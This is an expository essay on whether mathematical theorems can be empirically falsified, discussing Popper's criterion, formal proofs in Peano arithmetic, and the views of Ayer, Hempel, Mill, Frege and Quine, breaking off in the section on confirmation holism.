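# Can mathematical theorems be empirically falsified? Popper's criterion, mathematical induction and deductive proof

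## What it would mean to falsify a theorem

A theorem is a mathematical statement that has a proof from stated axioms. People usually count theorems among the most secure things anyone knows, because if a proof is correct, its conclusion follows from the axioms whatever anyone later measures or counts. New observations can, however, overturn a scientific law. Physicists replaced Newton's theory of gravitation after more than two centuries of success, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers has stood since about 300 BC. Philosophers have long asked whether an observation could nevertheless refute a theorem of pure mathematics, and the answer depends a good deal on what "refute" and "false" mean.

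Much of the vocabulary comes from Karl Popper (1902–1994), a Viennese philosopher of science who had trained as a teacher of mathematics and physics. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959; first published in German in 1934), he looked for a criterion to separate the statements of empirical science from all others.

### Popper's criterion

The usual criterion for science in the 1930s was that it proceeds by empirical induction, or inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. The conclusion of such an inference can be false even when every premise is true. In the book's opening chapter, *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, Popper argued that no number of observed white swans entitles people to conclude that all swans are white. But a single black swan is enough to show, by ordinary deduction, that the general statement is false.

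To test a theory, we derive a prediction from it together with initial conditions, which are statements about the particular case. For example, the law that any thread breaks when it carries a weight greater than its tensile strength implies nothing observable by itself, because it would be true even if there were no threads. (Similarly, as Popper remarked, "All swans are white" and "All swans are black" do not contradict each other. Together they imply only that there are no swans.) But if we add the initial conditions that a particular thread has a tensile strength of 1 lb and carries a weight of 2 lb, we can predict that it will break.

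Now suppose that the thread holds. The premises cannot all be true, because true premises never imply a false conclusion. Logicians call this step *modus tollens*: if *t* implies *p*, and *p* is false, then *t* is false. But if *t* implies *p* and *p* is true, *t* may still be false. The absurd theory that every thread breaks under any weight also implies that this thread will break, and it would still be false if the thread broke. Reports of particular cases can therefore contradict a universal statement, but no number of them implies it. Popper based his criterion on this asymmetry.

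*Modus tollens* refutes *t* as a whole, which includes the initial conditions. If the thread holds, the law may be wrong, or somebody may have misread the label on the reel. Popper accepted that the inference alone does not show which part of *t* is false.

A refuting report must be what Popper called a basic statement, a singular report that an observable event of some kind is occurring at a particular place and time. In the thread example, it would be "Here hangs a 1 lb thread, with 2 lb on it, unbroken." Popper left "observable" undefined, but thought it could be replaced by talk of the position and movement of physical bodies of ordinary size. This matters for arithmetic because numbers have no position and do not move.

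Popper (1996) wrote in *Realism and the Aim of Science* that a statement or theory is falsifiable if and only if at least one possible basic statement logically conflicts with it. He called such a basic statement a potential falsifier, and it need not be true. For example, "All swans are white" is falsifiable because it contradicts the report that a black swan stood by the statue of Empress Elizabeth in a Vienna park on the morning of 16 May 1934, a false report that Popper invented as an illustration.

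Why define the property by contradiction and not by the power to yield predictions? In a later chapter of the 1959 book, *Falsifiability*, Popper considered the alternative and found it too generous. From "Twice two is four" together with "Here is a black raven" one can derive "Here is a raven", yet the arithmetic has contributed nothing to the result. (Popper put mathematics, accordingly, on the non-empirical side of the line.)

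Purely existential claims also fail the test. A report of a black raven does not contradict the claim "There are white ravens," and neither does a report that a particular wood contains no ravens. Refuting the claim would require searching all of space and time. One white raven would verify it, however, just as one counterexample would refute a universal claim. Popper's stranger example was the claim that there is a ceremony whose exact performance forces the devil to appear. After any failed performance, a believer can reply that the celebrant left out an essential detail. An existential claim may become testable as part of a larger theory. Popper cited the element hafnium, which chemists had looked for in vain until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties.

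The standard example of a falsifiable theory is Einstein's theory of gravitation. In *Science* (1957), a lecture on how the criterion came about, Popper recalled the eclipse observations of 1919. The theory implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly displaced. The sun's glare normally hides such stars, so astronomers photographed them during an eclipse and could then compare the distances with those on a photograph of the same stars at night. Popper held that the theory would have been refuted if the displacement had been definitely absent. The risk impressed him, because before Einstein everyone would have expected the result that the theory excluded.

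Falsifiability is a logical property, so a falsifiable theory need not be false, and an apparent refutation of it may still be open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* separates the very simple logic of falsification from its practice, in which biased observation or measurement errors can make a sound theory look refuted. Popper held that no experiment conclusively disproves a theory, and gave the example of J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, in which positive charge fills the whole atom. Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden found that thin gold leaf sent back about one in 20,000 of the alpha particles they fired at it. This was almost incredible on Thomson's model but not logically impossible, so Ernest Rutherford and others had to decide to treat the model as falsified.

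A claim can also be protected from refutation by changing what its terms mean, which will matter for mathematics. Someone may insist that whiteness is essential to being a swan, and so refuse to count the black bird as one. For that person, no possible report contradicts "All swans are white", so the sentence is no longer falsifiable, even though its wording is the same. Popper therefore asked anyone who proposes a theory as empirical to say in advance what they would accept as a refutation.

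### Axioms, proofs and formal systems

Mathematicians establish their results by proof rather than by tests of this kind. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which either is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule of inference. Axioms are statements adopted without proof, and the last statement in the list is a theorem. Calling a statement an axiom does not imply that it is true, as Popper noted of his own usage.

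A very small example shows how this works. Write S(*x*) for the successor of *x*, the number that comes next after it, so that 1 is short for S(0) and 2 is short for S(S(0)). Take two axioms for addition:

- (A) *x* + 0 = *x*
- (B) *x* + S(*y*) = S(*x* + *y*)

Two rules are enough. One may put any number for *x* or *y* in an axiom, and one may replace an expression by another that an earlier line equates with it. Here is a proof that 1 + 1 = 2:

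1. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0), from axiom B with S(0) for *x* and 0 for *y*.
2. S(0) + 0 = S(0), from axiom A with S(0) for *x*.
3. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)), from line 1, with S(0) in place of S(0) + 0 as line 2 allows.

A reader can check every line without counting anything or holding any view about what numbers are, and so can a machine. Formal systems are designed to make this possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes a formal system roughly as a system of axioms with rules of inference for generating new theorems. The language, axioms and rules must all be explicit enough for a mechanical check.

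Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, points out, however, that when a mechanical procedure can recognise the axioms and the correct applications of the rules, one can also test mechanically whether a given text is a proof, but that systems strong enough for arithmetic usually have no such test for whether a given statement is a theorem. The reason is similar to that for the white ravens. "This statement is a theorem" is an existential claim, namely that a proof of the statement exists somewhere among infinitely many possible texts. Producing a proof verifies the claim, but a fruitless search, however long, does not refute it.

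A system is consistent if one cannot prove both a statement and its negation in it. Popper listed consistency first among the requirements on a set of axioms, and noted that it amounts to requiring that not every statement be derivable. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent arithmetic would contain a proof of 2 + 2 = 5 as well as the proof of 2 + 2 = 4. The claim that a system is consistent is universal, like the claim about swans, so one proof of a contradiction would refute it, but even a million proofs that produce no contradiction would not establish it.

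The standard formal system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on is Peano arithmetic, which takes its name from the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. In words, its axioms are these:

1. Zero is not the successor of any number.
2. If two numbers have the same successor, they are the same number.
3. Any number plus zero is that number.
4. Any number plus the successor of a second number is the successor of their sum.
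5. Any number times zero is zero.
6. Any number times the successor of a second number is the product of the two, plus the first number.
7. Whatever holds of zero, and passes from each number to its successor, holds of every number.

Axioms 3 and 4 are A and B from the small example. Axiom 7 is mathematical induction. Strictly, it is a family of axioms, one for each property the system's language can express. People disagree about whether it has anything but a name in common with induction from swans.

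In this system 2 + 2 = 4 has a proof that does not use induction at all. Klev, in *Sind die Zahlformeln beweisbar?* (the title asks whether the formulas of arithmetic are provable), sets it out as a chain of replacements:

2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4

Each step either spells out the definition of a numeral, such as 2 for S(1), or applies one of the two axioms for addition.

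### Four ways to call a theorem false

Someone who says that 2 + 2 = 4 is false might be denying the derivability claim, which is that 2 + 2 = 4 follows from the axioms. To defend that denial, they would have to find a faulty step in the chain above. Counting apples or pebbles is irrelevant to whether the derivation is valid. Even the discovery that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent would make the derivability claim worthless but not false, because every statement, including 2 + 2 = 4, follows in an inconsistent system.

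Or the speaker might accept the derivation and mean that the equation is untrue of the numbers. The rules of inference never lead from truths to a falsehood, so at least one of the axioms behind the derivation would have to be untrue as well. This is *modus tollens* again, with axioms in place of the physical theory and no observation. For example, Peano arithmetic contains a proof that 2 + 2 is not 0. On a clock with only four hours, numbered 0 to 3, two hours after 2 o'clock is 0 o'clock, so the theorem is untrue of the clock. Axiom 1 is untrue of it too, since on this clock 0 is the successor of 3. The proof is still valid, but the hours of the clock are not what Peano meant to describe. It is much harder to say what makes the axioms true of the natural numbers, and whether such objects exist.

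A third speaker might have physical things in mind. If one pours two litres of alcohol into two litres of water, the mixture fills only about 3.9 litres. This observation refutes the applied claim that the volumes of these liquids add up as the numbers do. The applied claim is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because "Here is a vessel holding 3.9 litres, into which someone has just poured two litres of each" is a basic statement that contradicts it. Nobody has proposed to correct arithmetic because of this result. One of the main disagreements among philosophers is whether that is because the experiment cannot refute the theorem, or only because chemists have found it more convenient to attribute the discrepancy to the liquids.

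Finally, people sometimes carelessly say "the theorem is false" when they mean that a text accepted as its proof contains an error. Even Leibniz's proof of 2 + 2 = 4, published in 1765, had a gap. He defined 2 as 1 + 1, 3 as 2 + 1 and 4 as 3 + 1, and then argued in three steps that 2 + 2 is 2 + 1 + 1, which is 3 + 1, which is 4. The logician Gottlob Frege pointed out the gap in 1884. As Klev explains, the definition of 2 gives 2 + (1 + 1), but the next step needs (2 + 1) + 1, and Leibniz had not justified moving the brackets. Axiom 4 justifies this, so the equation still holds. With harder theorems, the theorem itself may turn out to be false, and finding an error in the proof does not by itself show whether it is.

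Errors of this kind are a reason to call mathematicians fallible, but not to call their theorems falsifiable. "Fallible" means able to be mistaken, and applies to people and their methods. Frege gave 135,664 + 37,863 = 173,527 as an example of an equation that nobody sees to be true at a glance. A tired clerk could easily get the sum wrong, but it does not follow that any possible report of an observable event contradicts the equation. Conversely, "All swans are white" would remain falsifiable even if ornithologists never made a mistake. Popper thought the remedy for human error was much the same in mathematics and experimental science: the mathematician breaks the proof into steps small enough for any trained person to check, the experimenter describes the arrangement so that others can repeat it, and anyone who still doubts the result must say where it goes wrong.

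There are three main views on whether theorems can be falsified. Popper, A. J. Ayer and Carl Hempel placed mathematics outside empirical testing. John Stuart Mill, W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam held that it is tested by experience along with the rest of science. Imre Lakatos argued that it has its own kind of falsifiers. These philosophers disagree about the nature of mathematical induction and the significance of calculated cases, errors discovered in accepted proofs, and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

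## The view that experience cannot refute a theorem

Popper wanted his criterion to distinguish empirical science from mathematics, logic and metaphysics, a task he called the problem of demarcation in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*. The criterion therefore classes both theorems and metaphysical claims like "The world is my dream" as non-empirical, and a reader might suspect that something is wrong with both.

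Many philosophers in Vienna at the time would have shared the suspicion, at least about the dream. The positivists of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to rid philosophy of metaphysics, held that a sentence about the world has meaning only if observation can settle whether it is true. Popper objected that this test would also make the laws of physics meaningless, because no number of observations implies a universal law. His own criterion, he wrote, draws a line "inside meaningful language, not around it", so a sentence can fail it and still have meaning. Unlike "It will rain here tomorrow", the sentence "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not empirical, because no weather could refute it, but everyone understands it and it is true.

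Being unfalsifiable is therefore a fault only in a claim presented as empirical. A theory about the causes of an illness is defective if no patient's history could ever contradict it, because a medical theory is supposed to be testable against such evidence. Euclid's theorem about prime numbers is not presented as an empirical claim, so this criticism does not apply to it.

An unfalsifiable statement can still be criticised. Popper (1962) wrote in *Conjectures and Refutations* that when mathematicians do not know whether a statement is true, they try to refute it, then try to prove it if they fail, and alternate until they reach a decision or shelve the problem. He thought that physicists proceed in much the same way, except that they can also use observations. In mathematics the decisions are "generally final", since invalid proofs seldom escape detection for long. The theory that the world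 is a dream cannot be settled this way, and one can only ask how well it solves the problem that led someone to propose it.

### Why new evidence leaves a proof intact

On this view, a decision in mathematics is final, unlike one in physics, because a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. For example, if every multiple of 4 is even and 12 is a multiple of 4, it follows that 12 is even. The conclusion still follows if we add a third premise, such as "It is raining in Vienna" or "Most people in a survey thought that 12 was odd".

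This follows from the definition of validity. Popper called a rule of inference valid if and only if it has no counterexample, meaning a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Adding a premise can rule out cases in which all the premises are true but cannot add any, so it cannot create a counterexample. If the premises Γ imply φ, then Γ together with any further statement ψ also implies φ. Logicians call this property monotonicity.

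One can see the same thing in the text of a proof in a formal system. The three-line proof that 1 + 1 = 2 used two axioms for addition. If someone writes above it that two litres of alcohol and two litres of water make 3.9 litres, each line still follows from the axioms and the lines before it, so the text is still a proof.

Monotonicity holds even if the new premise contradicts the conclusion. If we add "12 is not even" to the first example, the three premises cannot all be true together, so there is still no case in which they are true and the conclusion is false. Someone who believed the new premise would have to give up one of the old ones. No new premise can therefore change the fact that a theorem follows from its axioms, but the theorem is guaranteed to be true only if the axioms are true.

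An empirical induction has no such guarantee. By the early nineteenth century, zoologists knew that dogs, horses, whales, bats and many other mammals bear live young, and they could reasonably infer that all mammals do. In 1884 the zoologist William Caldwell established in Australia that the platypus lays eggs. Every earlier report about dogs and whales remained true, but with this one true premise added, the evidence as a whole refuted the generalisation.

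(When someone finds a mistake in an accepted proof, the case is different from both of these. The argument was invalid all along, and only people's opinion of it has changed.)

### Two senses of "2 + 2 = 4"

If no observation bears on arithmetic, it may seem odd that arithmetic is so useful for counting and measuring. Popper took up this puzzle in 1946, at a symposium with the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle on why the calculi of logic and arithmetic apply to reality. His paper became chapter 9 of *Conjectures and Refutations*.

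Part of his answer was that the calculi do not apply to everything. People count crocodiles with the natural numbers, and nobody would say that a zoo has 3.6 of them. They need the real numbers to give the zoo's distance from Greenwich. Mathematicians designed each calculus to describe certain kinds of facts, so it is not surprising that it works for those and fails for others.

The statement "2 apples + 2 apples = 4 apples" is ambiguous. In one sense it is irrefutable, and Popper compared it to "All apples are apples". It is true because of the definitions of "2", "4", "+" and "=". Someone who asserts it in this sense is only saying that two ways of describing apples are equivalent, and is not describing any apples.

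In the other sense, the plus sign stands for a physical action. The equation then means that if somebody puts two apples into a basket, then two more, and takes none out, there will be four in it. This is a physical theory, or an applied claim in the terms used so far, and Popper pointed out that it is not universally true. If somebody puts two rabbits and then two more into a basket, there may soon be seven or eight, and if somebody puts two drops of water and then two more into a dry flask, there will never be four.

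Popper answered the objection that the examples are unfair because something has happened to the rabbits and the drops. He replied that in reality something happens all the time. If the equation holds only for objects to which nothing happens, it describes an abstract world of distinct, unchanging objects, which the real world resembles only to a degree. Apples resemble such objects quite well because they rot slowly. To tell whether people are speaking about reality, Popper asked whether they are ready to accept an empirical refutation. Someone who would defend "2 + 2 = 4" no matter how many rabbits were counted is using it in the first sense.

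Albert Einstein had drawn a similar distinction for geometry. In *Geometry and Experience*, a lecture to the Prussian Academy of Sciences, Einstein (1921) asked how mathematics could fit real objects so well if it is a product of thought that does not depend on experience. He answered that mathematical propositions are not certain as far as they refer to reality, and "as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality".

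His example was the axiom that exactly one straight line passes through any two points. On the older interpretation, everyone knows what points and straight lines are, and the axiom is self-evident. On the modern interpretation, the axioms are "free creations of the human mind", and the words "point" and "straight line" have only the meaning the axioms give them.

A small theorem illustrates this. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, because if they met at two, both lines would pass through the same two points, and the axiom allows only one line to do so. This proof does not depend on what a line looks like. The "points" could be three people, Anna, Ben and Carla, and the "lines" the three pairs they can form. Exactly one pair contains any two given people, so the axiom is true of them. The theorem must then be true of them as well, and two different pairs do have at most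 one person in common.

Einstein turned Euclid's geometry into a claim about physical objects by adding the proposition that solid bodies fit together as the bodies in that geometry do. He called the result practical geometry and described it as the most ancient branch of physics. Measurement can refute it, and his own theory of gravitation replaced the Euclidean version.

In a 1933 note, Popper adapted Einstein's remark to cover all of science. He wrote that a scientific statement is about reality only in so far as it is falsifiable. Falsifiability suits the question about theorems better than Einstein's term, certainty, because certainty is a state of mind. The tired clerk may be uncertain about 135,664 + 37,863 even though no observation could contradict the correct sum.

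### Five pairs that make nine, and six microbes

Two other philosophers asked what people would do if a count seemed to contradict arithmetic. A. J. Ayer, a young Oxford philosopher who had attended Vienna Circle meetings, imagined in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) counting what he took to be five pairs of objects and finding only nine. He would suppose that there had never been five pairs, that someone had removed an object while he was counting, that two objects had merged, or that he had miscounted. He would choose whichever explanation best fitted the other facts. He would never conclude that twice five is not always ten.

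The philosopher of science Carl Hempel used a similar example in *On the Nature of Mathematical Truth* (1945). Someone puts three microbes on a slide and then two more, counts them all, and gets six. Hempel thought that nobody would take this as evidence against 3 + 2 = 5, even for microbes. People would assume that the count was wrong or that a microbe had divided. The equation is true because "3 + 2" and "5" denote the same number, and it is not about how microbes behave.

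Both men were surely right about what people would do. But someone who saves "All swans are white" by refusing to call a black bird a swan does something similar, and Popper regarded that as cheating. Why is a similar move acceptable in arithmetic?

The swan-lover, by contrast, made a claim about birds and changed its meaning when a counterexample appeared. On Hempel's account, "3 + 2 = 5" never implied that the count would be five. That prediction needed a further, falsifiable assumption, that microbes neither divide nor disappear between counts. A count of six refutes either this assumption or the assumption that the counting was accurate, and another look through the microscope can show which. Ayer's explanations can be tested in the same way, for example by filming the table if he suspects a thief.

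Now suppose that the film shows nothing, and that people in every laboratory count nine things whenever they lay out five pairs. Nobody can find evidence that an object was taken or that two objects merged. This would be a serious crisis for physics. Physicists might decide that objects vanish without trace, or that the number of things on a table depends on how people arrange them. They would be giving up an assumption about objects. People could no longer use arithmetic to predict these counts, but all its theorems would still hold.

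Arithmetic has in fact lost a use in roughly this way. Popper pointed out that according to Einstein's special theory of relativity, velocities do not add up like ordinary quantities. Suppose that a spaceship moves away from the Earth at half the speed of light and fires a probe forwards at half the speed of light relative to the ship. By simple addition, the probe would leave the Earth at the speed of light. The theory instead gives the combined velocity as

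(*u* + *v*) / (1 + *uv*/*c*²),

where *u* and *v* are the two velocities and *c* is the speed of light. Here that is (0.5 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8 times the speed of light.

Popper allowed that one could still insist that velocities, by definition, add in the ordinary way. But "velocity" would then no longer mean what physicists measure, since they cannot define one concept in two different ways, and the calculus would no longer describe anything real. Physicists preferred to change the rule for velocities. They left arithmetic unchanged, and the new rule depends on it, since calculating the 0.8 requires adding 0.5 to 0.5 to get 1.

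### Logic for proving and logic for criticising

In a 1966 lecture included in *Objective Knowledge*, Popper connected the difference between mathematics and science with two uses of deduction. Mathematicians mostly use it to prove things, relying on the fact that a valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion. Empirical scientists use it to criticise theories, relying on *modus tollens*, by which a false conclusion shows that at least one premise is false.

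Popper therefore advised mathematicians to prove a theorem with as little logic as possible, because that shows what the theorem depends on. He thought critics should use the strongest logic available, the ordinary kind in which every statement is either true or false, because a weaker logic might fail to refute a false theory.

A theorem can itself serve to criticise a theory. In 1815 the English physician William Prout suggested that the atoms of all elements consist of hydrogen atoms, which would make every atomic weight a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists found that chlorine weighs about 35.5 times as much as hydrogen. No whole number lies between 35 and 36, so the hypothesis was false as it stood. (Natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, one heavier than the other.)

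The argument had two premises, Prout's hypothesis and a piece of arithmetic, and *modus tollens* shows only that they are not both true. Nobody blamed the arithmetic, which makes sense if the arithmetic is a logical truth and so holds in every possible case. There is then no case in which the hypothesis is true and the arithmetic fails, so the hypothesis alone implies that chlorine does not weigh 35.5 times as much as hydrogen, and the hypothesis must be the false premise.

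This reply depends on the supposition however the argument is presented. Calling arithmetic a rule for drawing conclusions, rather than a premise, does not protect it from refutation by the measurement. As Popper explained in the 1946 paper, logicians constantly turn rules of inference into formulas that they can use as premises, so a rule is no safer than a premise. If the chlorine measurement cannot refute arithmetic, that is because arithmetic has no counterexamples. Quine later disputed that any statement has this status permanently.

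A statement can also follow from the axioms without being true. In papers on logic from the late 1940s, Popper distinguished a derivation, which shows what follows from given premises, from a proof in a stricter sense, whose conclusion is true whatever the premises. Binder, Piecha and Schroeder-Heister (2022), in *The Logical Writings of Karl Popper*, suggest that he would have pursued the distinction further if he had kept publishing in logic.

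Popper came back to it near the end of his life, while writing about early Greek thought. In a note to *How the Moon might throw some of her Light ...* (1992), he observed that Parmenides argued from the premise "what is, is". Since this premise seems to be a tautology, a valid derivation from it would be a valid proof. In another note, he wrote that early Greek proofs were apparently mostly indirect. Such a proof takes an assertion and brings it to disgrace, which is roughly what the Greek word for this kind of refutation means. In 1994, a few weeks before his death, he spoke of "absolute proofs", which make no assumptions. He believed that mathematicians had neglected them since Euclid made everything axiomatic.

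His example was a proof in Plato's dialogue *Meno*. Socrates asks a boy who has never studied geometry how to double the area of a square whose sides are 2 feet long. The boy first tries sides of 4 feet, which give an area of 16 square feet instead of 8, and then sides of 3 feet, which give 9. Socrates then puts four of the original squares together to form the 4-foot square, and draws a diagonal across each so that the four diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts its small square into halves of 2 square feet, and the tilted square contains four of these halves, so its area is 8 square feet.

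The boy's argument seems to assume something, for instance that four squares fit together around a point without gaps, although he appeals to no axioms and most people who follow the drawing feel no need of them. This assumption fails on the surface of a globe, where no figure has four straight sides (arcs of great circles) and four right angles. It is hard to see how a proof could make no assumptions unless it started from something as empty as "what is, is". But the case against empirical refutation does not need absolute proofs, because a proof from axioms is enough to establish the derivability claim.

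### Does an irrefutable theorem say anything?

Popper thought that a law of nature is more informative the more it rules out. A theorem rules out nothing that anyone could observe, so by this standard it would seem to be uninformative.

Popper accepted that experience cannot refute plain logical truths. Bertrand Russell and some others had regarded the rules of logic as the most general laws of nature, true of every object. Popper objected that this overlooks the difference between "All rocks are heavy" and "All rocks are rocks". The second sentence is true because no fact could falsify it, and for that reason it asserts nothing about any fact.

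It is harder to call Euclid's theorem on primes as trivial as "rocks are rocks", because people who read the proof for the first time feel that they have learned something, and they have.

Ayer thought mathematics can surprise people because human minds are limited. Few people can see at a glance that 91 × 79 = 7189, even though the definitions settle it, so they need to calculate and may be surprised by the result. A being with unlimited intelligence would see everything that its definitions implied and would take no interest in mathematics. Hempel compared mathematics to a juice extractor, because it cannot produce more factual information than the assumptions contain but may produce much more than anyone expected. In the 1946 paper, Popper similarly described reasoning as a way to obtain information that people's original information did not explicitly state.

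Thirty-two dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover an ordinary 64-square chessboard in 12,988,816 different ways. A well-known puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Someone could spend years trying, but it is impossible. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so the remaining board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each.

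The theorem seems to imply that nobody will ever cover a real board of this kind with dominoes. But it implies this only if we also assume that the board and the dominoes keep their shape, that no domino lies on top of another, and so on. If someone showed us a covered board, we would look for a trimmed domino. The theorem excludes only the self-contradictory description of a board with 32 squares of one colour, 30 of the other and a perfect covering. So it rules out no possible observation, though it is still worth knowing.

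Another of Popper's answers concerns language. People who had only five numerals and the word "many" could not state that one field holds six more sheep than another. Arithmetic would let them describe such relations, even if no theorem of arithmetic itself describes sheep.

One might doubt that these answers work for all of mathematics, because Euclid's theorem is about infinitely many numbers, and nothing of the kind follows from "All rocks are rocks". Hempel thought one could derive arithmetic from definitions and the principles of logic, but he had to count among those principles an axiom of infinity, which is roughly the assumption that there are infinitely many objects. This is a substantial claim, and it is not obviously a matter of logic.

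One reply is to accept that theorems have content but deny that it concerns anything observable. Euclid's theorem is then informative because it is about numbers, and observation cannot refute it because numbers are not physical. Popper moved in this direction in the 1960s, arguing that people invented the sequence of natural numbers but had to discover which of them are prime. This position drops the comparison with "All apples are apples" but keeps the conclusion that no basic statement contradicts the theorem.

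### Quine's regress

Ayer also had an explanation of why no experience can refute logic and mathematics. He said that their principles are universally true because we never allow them to be anything else, and that we could not abandon them without breaking the rules that govern our use of words. In *Truth by Convention*, also published in 1936, W. V. Quine argued that an explanation of this kind cannot be complete.

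Definitions alone do not make an equation true. Suppose that "5" is short for "3 + 2". Then 3 + 2 = 5 is short for 3 + 2 = 3 + 2, which is true only given the logical principle that everything is identical with itself. So if mathematics is true by convention, logic must be as well.

There are infinitely many logical truths, and nobody can adopt them one at a time. The conventions would have to be general, for example "Every sentence of the form 'If *p*, then *p*' shall count as true". Consider how one would use this to show that "If it snows, then it snows" is true:

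1. Every sentence of the form "If *p*, then *p*" is true.
2. "If it snows, then it snows" is a sentence of that form.
3. So "If it snows, then it snows" is true.

The step from the first two lines to the third is itself a logical inference. If it too is correct only by convention, we need another general convention to justify it, and we must make another inference to apply that convention to this case, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll had made much the same point in 1895, in a dialogue in which a tortoise accepts Achilles' premises but keeps asking him to write down one more before it will accept the conclusion.

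Quine considered the possibility that people adopt conventions through their behaviour and put them into words later, if at all. He did not think this was absurd, but he doubted that calling such behaviour a convention explained anything when nobody had ever chosen or stated it.

Someone who shares Ayer's view can reply, as Ryle might have, that Achilles should never have started writing down extra premises. Ryle held that rules of inference are rules of procedure, which people can follow without stating them, much as a pianist can play well without being able to explain how. On this view, the tortoise lacks a skill that another premise will not supply. This seems right about how people reason, but it does not explain why this skill leads from true premises to true conclusions when other skills would not.

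Rudolf Carnap, the leading logician of the Vienna Circle, later gave convention a more modest role. In his account, people choose what their words mean, and this settles which statement the sentence "All black dogs are dogs" expresses. They have no further choice about whether that statement is true.

Popper had less to defend, because he never claimed that people make logic true by agreeing on it. His definition of validity requires only that there be no counterexample. Showing that there is none requires reasoning, which itself uses logic, so the justification is somewhat circular. But neither this circularity nor Quine's argument supplies a possible observation that would contradict a theorem. Quine's argument does undermine Ayer's reason for thinking that there could never be grounds to give one up. Quine later proposed instead that people hold on to logic and arithmetic because so much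 of the rest of science depends on them.

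## The view that mathematics faces experience together with science

Long before Ayer and Hempel, John Stuart Mill gave a very different account of why people trust arithmetic. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he argued that its first principles are generalisations from experience, like the belief that food nourishes. He thought they seem more certain than other generalisations only because everyone has confirmed them constantly since early childhood and nobody has met an exception.

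Mill rejected the theory that "Two and one are three" merely explains the word "three", because he thought it absurd that people could discover facts about nature by exchanging one name for another. He granted that "two pebbles and one pebble" and "three pebbles" name the same pebbles, but said that the two phrases name them in different states. Three pebbles in one parcel look different from two with a third lying apart, and people have learned by handling things that they can turn either arrangement into the other. In Mill's view, the equation states this fact. He also held that there are no numbers in the abstract, and that ten must mean ten bodies, ten sounds or ten beats of the pulse.

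He added that most uses of arithmetic also assume equal units. One troy pound (about 373 grams) and one avoirdupois pound (about 454 grams) do not make two pounds of either kind.

William Whewell, a Cambridge philosopher and historian of science, held that experience can show what is the case but never what must be. Since nobody can imagine three and two making seven, he concluded that the truth that they make five does not rest on experience. Mill replied that what people can imagine depends on what they are used to. Educated people, for example, had once been unable to conceive of anyone living on the far side of the Earth. Whewell himself had written that we cannot conceive of chemical elements combining except in definite proportions, although that law was so recent that its discoverer was still alive.

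Mill was willing to accept far-reaching consequences of this view. In a later book he quoted a story by the barrister James Fitzjames Stephen about a world in which a fifth thing appears whenever anyone puts two pairs of things together. Stephen thought that two and two would make five in such a world. But if an inhabitant painted the four original things red, there would be four red things and one unpainted thing, and the inhabitant could explain the total by 4 + 1 = 5. The story therefore seems to describe a world where physics is strange but arithmetic is the same as ours.

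### Frege's objections

In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), Frege attacked Mill's view that the definition of each number reports an observed fact. He asked what fact anyone had observed about 777,864, and who had ever seen or touched 0 pebbles. He also remarked that, on Mill's view, it is lucky that not everything in the world is nailed down, because otherwise nobody could move the third pebble away from the other two, and 2 + 1 would not be 3.

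Some things cannot be gathered or moved apart, such as the strokes of a clock or the ways of solving an equation. We can also ask how many blind people there are in Germany without assembling them. Even a heap has no single number, because the number depends on what one decides to count. The same pack, for example, is 52 cards and four suits.

Mill could answer some of this. He said that sounds and pulse beats have numbers too, so he cannot have thought that people count only heaps. He also thought that people deduce facts about large numbers from facts about small ones, using the axiom that the sums of equals are equal. In the 1980s the philosopher Philip Kitcher improved the account by treating arithmetic as a description of what an ideal collector with no limits of time or strength could do, much as the ideal gas law describes a gas whose molecules take up no room. This version covers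 numbers as large as 777,864. But physicists add correcting terms to the gas law when they deal with real gases, whereas nobody corrects arithmetic when a real collector loses count.

Frege's most damaging objection was that Mill confused arithmetic with its applications. If someone pours two volumes of liquid into five and does not get seven, that does not refute 5 + 2 = 7, because the plus sign does not stand for pouring. Popper draws the same distinction with his two senses of "2 + 2 = 4". Frege also suspected that Mill's account was circular, because measuring how strongly observations support a generalisation requires probability theory, which relies on arithmetic.

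Frege was more tolerant of doubts about geometry than of doubts about arithmetic. One can deny Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and go on reasoning without contradiction, but if one tries to deny a fundamental proposition about numbers, "complete confusion ensues", in the translation that Encyclopedia.pub quotes. This claim is too strong as it stands, because the clock with four hours violates the first Peano axiom and confuses nobody. Frege could have replied, correctly, that the hours on the clock are not the numbers people count with, but then the confusion comes from changing the subject.

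### Why a failed prediction has many suspects

Quine (1951) argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that statements about the world face experience "only as a corporate body", not one at a time. This view is now called confirmation holism. Quine did not claim that people learn individual equations by looking at pebbles.

One of the two dogmas is that some statements are true purely because of what they mean. The other is that every remaining statement has its own range of experiences that would count for or against it. Quine thought that the dogmas are fundamentally the same. If each statement has such a range, we can easily imagine a limiting case, a statement that every possible experience confirms, and it would be true purely because of what it means. If no statement has its own range, there is no such limiting case.

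The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already made this point about physics. Popper, too, accepted that a failed prediction shows only that the law and the initial conditions cannot all be true. Quine held that the error could also lie in *M*, the mathematics needed to calculate the prediction.

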